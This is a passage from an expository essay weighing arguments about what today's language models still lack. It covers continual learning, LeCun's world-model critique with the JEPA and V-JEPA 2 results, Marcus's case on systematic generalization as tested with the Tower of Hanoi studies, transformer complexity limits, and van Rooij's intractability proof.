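Patel's June essay describes a newer idea, on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a week's work, a model that still has the whole week in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without that context is the student. The student attempts a task. If the teacher gives the next token a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%, training moves the student towards 70%. This comparison happens at every token, so it provides much more information than a single reward at the end, and no program has to mark the work. But the student can't learn anything from the week that the teacher didn't learn.

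A more speculative idea is for the model to build a simulation of its job and practise in it. A system called EfficientZero did this for Atari games, and after two hours with a new game it would probably beat a human novice. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Companies also have reasons to keep weights fixed. A model that learned from every user could learn racism from some of them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests might no longer apply once a model has changed.

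In 2025 Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. This looks unlikely with less than a month of the year left. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind still lists the lack of continual learning among the limitations of current models in an essay that *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarized in late November. He adds that researchers disagree about whether existing architectures can overcome it.

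### Patel's change of mind

On 13 November 2026 Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. The second is that models had quickly gone from failing at well-defined problems in mathematics to solving famous ones. Patel thinks AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because a company only needs a new method to work and doesn't need to understand why.

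Patel still considered the missing part important. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He had changed his mind about how soon the remaining abilities would arrive, because he now expects automated researchers to compress years of progress into one year. Kokotajlo had made almost the same argument in a comment on the 2025 essay, where he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028.

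Others doubt that automation will speed up AI progress so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a runaway acceleration in the next three years at 10–20%, because better AI would still have roughly fixed computing power and data to work with. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to make experiments far easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each further unit of AI progress has been costing more.

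Another reason for doubt comes from Patel's own June essay, in which he argued that models improve fastest on tasks they can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point, which isn't possible with building a business or winning an election. A test of whether a model has become a better video editor after six months can't be repeated that way either. In November he answered that researchers can use quicker tests, such as how fast a system masters a new video game, and that general methods often spread beyond the task they were invented for, as the transformer spread from translation. This is a good answer for efficient learning, but it is less convincing for forgetting and loss of plasticity, because both can take a long sequence of tasks to appear.

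## Understanding and predicting the physical world

The transition model in Sutton's proposed agent predicts what an action will cause. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack this ability more than any other, and that no amount of text will supply it. In 2024 he called language models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*.

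LeCun's fuller statements are milder than that one, which sounds like the different-problem claim. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a 2022 interview, he allowed that such models might be a component of a future intelligent system. In the design he now describes, a language model handles conversation, code and mathematics while other parts predict and plan. So he is making a missing-part claim, which he has defended with four arguments that vary widely in quality.

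### Errors that multiply

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they continue from their own output, so later text builds on any earlier mistake. In posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun supposes that each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step |
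|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

Training can reduce the error rate e, but making errors ten times rarer only allows answers ten times as long. LeCun was still using this argument in September 2025, when he told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, 2025).

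The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three: every token is equally likely to go wrong, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

The assumption about recovery matters most. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance per step of recovering. In the long run, it will be right about 95% of the time.

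The long tasks that models now finish would be almost impossible under LeCun's assumptions. The shortened Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines. If each line had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a permanent mistake, the chance of getting every line right would be 0.05%. But mistakes don't have to be permanent, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

Compounding errors still matter when a job has to be done reliably. The best public models METR has measured have a 50% chance of finishing a 27-hour task. If failures occur at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, the same models would have a 90% chance on tasks of about four hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 23 minutes. A system also can't recover from a mistake that can't be undone. According to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's account of a 2026 interview with LeCun, a user can ask a chatbot again,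 but a robot's wrong action is often irreversible. The argument is a good reason to worry about a language model that controls a robot, though it doesn't show that language models are doomed.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues that text contains little data compared with what a child sees. In 2024 he put a model's training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* says this would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours would have taken in about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

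Reports of this calculation disagree. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, which covers a later debate, gives the same rate of 20 megabytes a second but a total of only 10^14 bytes, which would require a rate of 2 megabytes a second. It says this total matches the amount of training data used for the largest language models.

| Rate through the eyes | Bytes by age four | Compared with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
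|---|---|---|---|
| 2 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10^14 | 6 times as much | About the same |
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10^15 | 58 times as much | 12 times as much |

So the child has taken in at least as many bytes as the model by any of these figures. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 7 billion bytes, even at the lower rate, and learns very little. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimate counts words instead of raw signals, and by that count a person's experience is far smaller than a model's.

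Children born blind also learn that objects fall and that things still exist when out of reach. They probably learn this by touch, as LeCun could reply, but then the optic nerve's data rate isn't what matters.

LeCun's own research provides another reason for doubt. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project he worked on, trained a model on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model can't do most of what a four-year-old can. Either children learn much more from each hour, perhaps because they can move around and touch things, or they start with more built in.

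### What words leave out

LeCun's third argument is that people never write down most of what they know about the physical world, because everyone already knows it. His example, in 鉅亨網, is someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too.

Leading models now learn from images and video as well as text, so the argument has to be that they don't learn the right things from what they see. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. It tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent videos. The answers are things an attentive adult would infer without seeing them directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus.

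Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, but only 6.6% without the pictures, so its correct answers mostly depended on them. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers from the models. About 53% came from misperceiving something visible, such as a size or the direction someone was facing, and 41% from failing to infer something hidden. Only 5% came from faulty logic. This is roughly what LeCun would expect of systems that reason well in language but understand the physical world poorly.

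Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help. On questions about what had happened before a scene, Astra's score fell 14 points between two of its higher reasoning-effort settings. Software tools for examining the pictures helped more, raising the best score to 59.3% on a subset of 388 questions. But the models still mistook overlaps in a flat picture for objects lining up in space almost as often (101 errors, down from 102), since enlarging a photograph doesn't show how far away things are.

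The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a similar result with older models. The researchers blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models lose details when they turn an image into a language-like form before reasoning about it.

Clark draws almost the opposite conclusion from Humanity's Sixth Sense. Many people had assumed that visual reasoning would need a separate model of space, and he thinks language models do well enough to count against that assumption. The speed of improvement supports him, with scores rising from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, to 53.6% for Astra, from September. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers kept only the 522 out of 3,466 whose answers every reviewer agreed on. That doesn't explain a gap of nearly 40 points, but a gap that has shrunk so quickly is weak evidence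 of a permanent limit.

### Do language models predict consequences?

The most important of the four arguments is about planning. Before crossing a road, you imagine what will happen if you step out now and if you wait. LeCun says a language model has no simulator for predicting outcomes like this. It can write that a car might hit you, but only because people write such things, and it chooses between plans by how good they sound.

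Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a public debate with LeCun in December 2025. He compared predicting the next token to natural selection, another simple rule that has produced great complexity. He argued that a network has to develop methods for working things out if it is to predict text well enough. As evidence, he said that models could solve Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers had found unprogrammed pathways inside models for doing mathematics. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

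The mathematical results of 2026 have confirmed Brown's last point. LeCun can accept these results, since he already treats mathematics as a task for language models. In the debate, he answered that text is unusually easy to predict and that no robot could yet clear a dinner table. But conceding mathematics to language models weakens his argument about compounding errors, because a long proof has many steps.

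Researchers have also looked for world models inside networks trained to predict sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the board itself, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, which showed that it had a model of the game and used it to predict moves.

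Other results are less encouraging. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides, and it learned to give valid directions nearly all the time. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. A year later, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

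These were small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they show what predicting sequences can produce but not what the best language models contain. Astra's maze program, which checked its predictions against the screen, shows that a language model can at least build a simulator when it needs one. LeCun's claim that these models can't predict consequences is therefore too strong. The taxi network fits a weaker version of his argument, that training to predict the next token can produce a world model that works on ordinary routes but fails when a detour is needed.

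### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun doesn't want to train models to predict pixels instead of words. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can list all the ways a video might continue. If you push an open bottle of water, you know it may fall over, but not which way or where each drop will land. A network trained to predict the exact picture tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. LeCun told ZDNET that his earlier attempts to predict the next frame of a video this way had been "a complete failure".

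In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out details that nobody could predict. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also worked on, presents a particularly simple version.

One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes those numbers and an action, such as a push to the left, and predicts the numbers for the next frame. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

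loss = (predicted encoding − actual encoding)² + 0.1 × spread penalty

Without the penalty, training could end in a useless solution called collapse. If the encoder turned every frame into 192 zeros, for example, every prediction would be perfect, but the encodings would contain no information about the world. To prevent this, software measures the encodings of many frames along 1,024 random directions. The penalty is small if they form a bell curve along each direction and large if they are bunched together.

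To use the finished model, you give it a picture of the goal. The encoder converts this picture and the current scene into numbers. A search program then generates 300 random sequences of actions, and the predictor works out where each would lead. The program keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, generates 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times. The system needs no rewards or demonstrations of the task, because it chooses actions by their predicted consequences.

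### Robot arms and a T-shaped block

V-JEPA 2 first learned from its million hours of video by predicting the encodings of hidden patches. Assran and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They compared the resulting model with a version of Octo, which was trained to imitate successful robot movements, using arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. Each model made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

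| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

The percentages are rough, as shown by the odd result that moving a cup succeeded more often than grasping one. But V-JEPA 2 was clearly better with a cup. It also did better than Cosmos, a model that predicts video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and never moved either object. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every detail is wasteful.

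Octo is a vision-language-action model, a type of model that extends the methods of language models to robots. LeCun says this approach has basically failed. 鉅亨網 cites a 2025 study, VLATest, in which changes to the lighting or camera angle greatly reduced the success of seven such models. V-JEPA 2 has a similar weakness, since the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. For tasks that involved moving an object, they also gave it two pictures of intermediate steps, so it didn't have to plan the whole task.

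V-JEPA 2 has the same problem with compounding errors that LeCun finds in language models. Each prediction builds on the one before, so predictions further into the future are less accurate. The remedy is to carry out only the first planned action, observe the result and plan again. The new information lets the system correct itself, which is also how a language model can recover from a mistake.

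LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. In a simulated task called Push-T, where a dot must push a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded 96% of the time. A rival model with a large pretrained image encoder reached 92%, and LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster. When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the picture, its success rate fell to 86%, which again suggests that visual detail is a distraction. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but not significantly when one changed colour.

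However, the researchers trained a separate model for each of four small simulated worlds, and the goals were never more than 25 time steps away. In the simplest world, which has two rooms and a door, LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals. The paper is good evidence that the method works, but not that it leads to general intelligence.

Some people who want world models think the models should still predict images. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a system from Abu Dhabi that predicts changes in an internal summary and turns the result back into video. Its designers say this lets them check the predictions against what actually happens.

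### A billion dollars for another approach

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Its investors include the chip company Nvidia and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at Meta's AI research laboratory, runs the company.

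AMI Labs wants to sell systems for factories, robots and health care, and eventually to build what The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* calls a universal world model. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that a co-founder, Michael Rabbat, said in September that the work was still at the research stage and gave no date for a product. AMI Labs' funding shows that investors take LeCun's idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that he is right, especially since investors have put far more into language models.

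### Superintelligence and the driving test

On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Tesla's chief, Elon Musk, wrote that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He pointed out that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive without human help in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

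One objection that NDTV (2026) collected is that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is true, but it's close to LeCun's own point, since he thinks those years produce the world model that makes 20 hours of lessons enough. His critics would need to show that a machine with comparable preparation could learn as quickly.

Another person said that the level-5 label is irrelevant because superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis in parts of several American cities, and its own researchers have found that the taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The taxis aren't level 5, because they operate only in areas the company has chosen, but they are a good reason not to assume that machines can't drive.

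LeCun conceded in 2022 that level-5 cars might be possible without common sense, though engineers would have to "engineer the hell out of it". So even a perfect self-driving car wouldn't prove him wrong. His main concern is how much preparation and experience a machine needs, so his driving example is an argument about efficient learning, much like Chollet's.

A third person compared LeCun's reply to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Critics have cited many failures that AI overcame a year or two later. But the comparison is only a reason to expect robots to improve, and LeCun was answering a claim about what AI can already do. He was right that superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, hadn't arrived.

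LeCun also told his interviewer that by early 2027 everyone will find it obvious that AI needs a new paradigm, though 鉅亨網 adds that he doesn't expect anyone to have a solution by then. In September 2026 he was still telling an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Sutskever and Hassabis already agree that something is missing, but OpenAI is still counting on further pretraining, so LeCun has very little time left to convince everyone.

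## Reasoning by general rules

LeCun thinks language models mainly lack a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus thinks they lack something more abstract, because neural networks don't reliably learn a general rule and apply it to everything it covers. A person who knows that adding zero leaves a number unchanged can say that 4,871,206 plus zero is 4,871,206 without having seen that sum. Applying a known rule correctly to new combinations of familiar elements is called systematic generalization. The argument that neural networks lack this ability predates ChatGPT by more than thirty years.

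### John loves Mary

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that you never meet anyone who understands "John loves Mary" but can't understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by proposing that the mind builds thoughts from structured symbols, in this case with one slot for the lover and another for the loved one. A mind that can fill the slots one way can also fill them the other way round. Reasoning works similarly. You can infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of cheese and cows chew cud" by the same rule that lets you infer "A" from "A and B", whatever A and B stand for.

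A neural network doesn't have to work like this. It could have one unit that responds to "John loves Mary" and another that responds to "Mary loves John", and training could strengthen the first without affecting the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could train a network to handle both sentences. They objected that the architecture doesn't guarantee this, whereas in people the two abilities always come together. If a network contained structured symbols, they would have called it another way of running a symbolic system, much as transistors are a way of running software.

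The demand for a guarantee makes this argument hard to test, because a network could pass every test and still lack that guarantee. Symbols alone don't provide it either. A programmer could easily write a symbolic program that accepts John as the one who loves but rejects Mary in that role. So a systematic mind needs general rules as well as symbols, and a network might be able to learn such rules.

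Language models have no trouble with the example of Mary's feelings about John, but they have failed in a very similar way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in their context, so the problem was in how they recalled what they had learned in training. People have a milder version of this problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

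### Copying an odd number

Marcus's version of the argument, in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, makes a more definite prediction. Suppose a simple network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers such as 0110 and 1100, which end in 0. A person given the same examples would guess that the rule is to copy the number and would copy 1111 correctly, but the network would output 1110.

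The reason is in the training procedure, which changes each weight by

change = learning rate × error × input

The last input digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output was always supposed to be 0, so the network learned to produce 0 there. Learning to copy the other three digits didn't help, because each output digit has its own weights. Marcus uses the term "training space" for the range that the examples cover, and argues that networks generalize well inside it and poorly outside. A person has a rule with a variable, "the output is x, whatever x is", which also applies outside that range.

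Designers can fix this particular failure by using the same weights for every digit. Transformers similarly process every token with the same weights. But Marcus thought the underlying problem remained. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model with 2 billion parameters that still got many multiplications wrong after researchers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic examples. He said a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball but terrible for multiplication.

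His remedy is to join networks to symbolic systems, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. The network recognizes patterns, and a program with explicit rules and variables does the reasoning. The two traditions have competed since the 1950s. Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules and saved one computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. But people had to enter every rule by hand, and the programs failed when something unforeseen happened. Networks can learn for themselves and handle almost any request, but they calculate plausible answers, which aren't always true.

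### A hundred thousand small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), the cognitive scientist Lake and the linguist Baroni set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They gave 25 people a made-up language whose words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. After studying 14 examples, the participants interpreted new and sometimes longer phrases exactly right about 81% of the time.

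Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 different languages of this kind. Words changed meaning between languages, so memorizing that "dax" meant red didn't help. The network had to work out each language from a few examples and combine its words correctly. The researchers also trained it on some of the mistakes people typically make, such as treating "fep" as the name of another colour. On the test language, with its weights fixed, it got about 82% right and made mistakes similar to people's. GPT-4 did worse than both the network and people, according to Devitt's account of the work for New York University.

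This refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't be systematic unless someone builds symbols into it. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's claim, because on other tests the network got every answer wrong when the output had to be longer, or the sentence structure more complex, than anything in its training. In effect, Lake and Baroni enlarged the training space from one language to a family of languages, and the network still failed outside it.

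### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent evidence for Marcus's view is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). It used puzzles that researchers can make harder without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

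One rule solves the puzzle for any number of discs. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The last column below uses the critic Alex Lawsen's estimate that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them |
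|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, generally with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning helped on medium ones, but both kinds of model failed beyond a certain size. Claude solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time, but models began to fail at seven or eight. As the reasoning models approached this point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

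Even when the models were given the algorithm and only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude was also inconsistent. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who can be left with whom. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this may be because the web has fewer examples of the puzzle, which is what Marcus would expect.

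Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. He also argued that models couldn't list the moves for very tall towers within the token limit, and that their outputs sometimes stated that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

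Apple accepted some of this in a later version of the paper. It dropped towers of more than 12 discs and the unsolvable crossings, but replied that the main failures occurred on smaller puzzles. Lawsen estimated that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 discs, and he conceded that most models failed on much smaller towers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test and found limits of about seven or eight discs, even though no answer ran out of tokens. So the output limit doesn't explain the Hanoi result.

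*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that some of Apple's versions of the River Crossing puzzle were unsolvable, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve versions with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when it worked in stages.

Lawsen's experiment with programs is harder to judge. A program that works for any number of discs is a general rule in Marcus's sense. Apple compares using one to using software in a calculus exam, and adds that solutions to Hanoi are probably in the training data. The second objection is a good one, because many programming textbooks include this puzzle. A fairer test would use rules the model had never seen, and Astra's programs for unfamiliar games come much closer to that.

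### Slips that add up

A model may fail to carry out a rule because it lacks the rule or because it makes a mistake in applying it. Marcus acknowledged in 2025 that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs.

Independent errors can't explain Apple's results. With eight discs, Claude's first mistake typically came at about move 40, which suggests an error rate of around 2.5% per move. At that rate it would have solved five discs less than half the time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors, which LeCun uses in his argument about long answers, fits badly on long repetitive tasks.

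They propose that a transformer pays slightly the wrong amount of attention to each token, and that these small errors add up over the task until one of them tips the model into choosing a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

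where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, for example, it gives these results:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

Accuracy stays high and then drops steeply, although the model follows the same procedure throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It generally fitted well, including on some tasks where they gave the models the algorithm, but it failed completely on one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

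The same problem affects a newer study. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They assumed that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop would reveal pattern matching. But small errors made at a steady rate can also produce a sudden drop, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. The results do show that the sharp drops persisted in the models of late 2025.

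If the errors are slips, checking each step should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. For each move, it collected votes from separate calls to a language model until one answer was far enough ahead. Suppose each vote is independent and right 99% of the time, and an answer needs a lead of four votes. The chance of choosing a wrong move is then about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of getting the whole puzzle right is about 99%.

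The researchers told the models which strategy to use, so the experiment tested whether they could carry out a rule rather than find one. The models Apple tested had failed to carry out a rule they were given, while these language models did it a million times in a row. Marcus could fairly point out that an ordinary program does the same thing in about a second, and that the software dividing up the work and counting the votes is itself symbolic.

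### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study from November, measures slips in newer models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

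A fall of this size doesn't imply that the models failed to grasp a rule. A model that has a 97% chance of getting each question right, with independent errors, will get four in a row right 89% of the time. The error rate is also probably lower on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong.

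The kinds of errors matter more for Marcus's argument. About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. So most of the remaining failures fit LeCun's complaint better than Marcus's. Still, whatever the cause, an assistant that gets one in thirty easy questions wrong is a problem for anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised.

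### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some critics argue that transformers have mathematical limits that no training can remove. A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so a longer question adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

Suppose someone puts five different cups in a row and reads out a list of 1,024 swaps, and you have to say where each cup ends up. You could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, which leaves 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on until one is left after ten rounds. A million swaps would take about twenty rounds. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, widely believe that no method can do this in a number of rounds that stays fixed as the list gets longer.

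In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a standard transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems solvable in a fixed number of rounds of simple parallel counting. If theorists are right that tracking the swapped cups is not such a problem, every such transformer will fail on some long enough list of swaps.

Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit. The model can write the new order of the cups after each swap and read it back before dealing with the next one, so it takes more steps for a longer list. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the question's length (its square, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So the limit applies to a model that has to answer at once, and people no longer use models that way for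 difficult problems.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small networks to solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight discs, then tested them on taller towers. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, got at least 99.75% of the tokens right with 12 discs. But the 12-disc solution has 4,095 moves, and whether Mamba got all of them right depended on the random numbers it started training with. Pythia, a transformer, never got more than 93% of the tokens right and couldn't solve the longer puzzles.

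### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved something much stronger, that creating a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. This means that the time required grows impossibly fast. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

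The proof assumes an engineer who can collect perfect examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer may use any learning method, but must produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, at least slightly more often than random guessing would. The theorem is that no method can always achieve this in polynomial time unless computers can also quickly solve every problem in a huge class called NP, which nearly everyone believes is impossible. Anyone with such a method could use it to distinguish data that follow a short rule from data that no short rule predicts better than chance, and earlier work had shown that this is hard.

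The engineer in the proof gets better data than any real company, so van Rooij and colleagues think the real task must be harder. But the theorem also makes the engineer's job much harder, because it applies "without additional assumptions on the class of models", as Neerlandistiek (2024) reports from one of van Rooij's talks.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a related flaw. The paper's introduction is about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer could generate efficiently, including some that cannot be learned. For example, if everyone in a country answered every question in an unbreakable code, nobody could learn to predict their answers without the key. Real people are much more predictable, or children would never learn to behave like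 them.

Van Rooij could answer that a child starts with a human brain, which is already suited to the task, but that would concede that a learner with suitable built-in tendencies can succeed. Every neural network has built-in tendencies, and the theorem doesn't show that they are the wrong ones. Guerzhoy thinks a proof of this sort would have to deal with those tendencies and define "human-like" precisely. He claims only that nobody has proved that AGI is impossible by learning.

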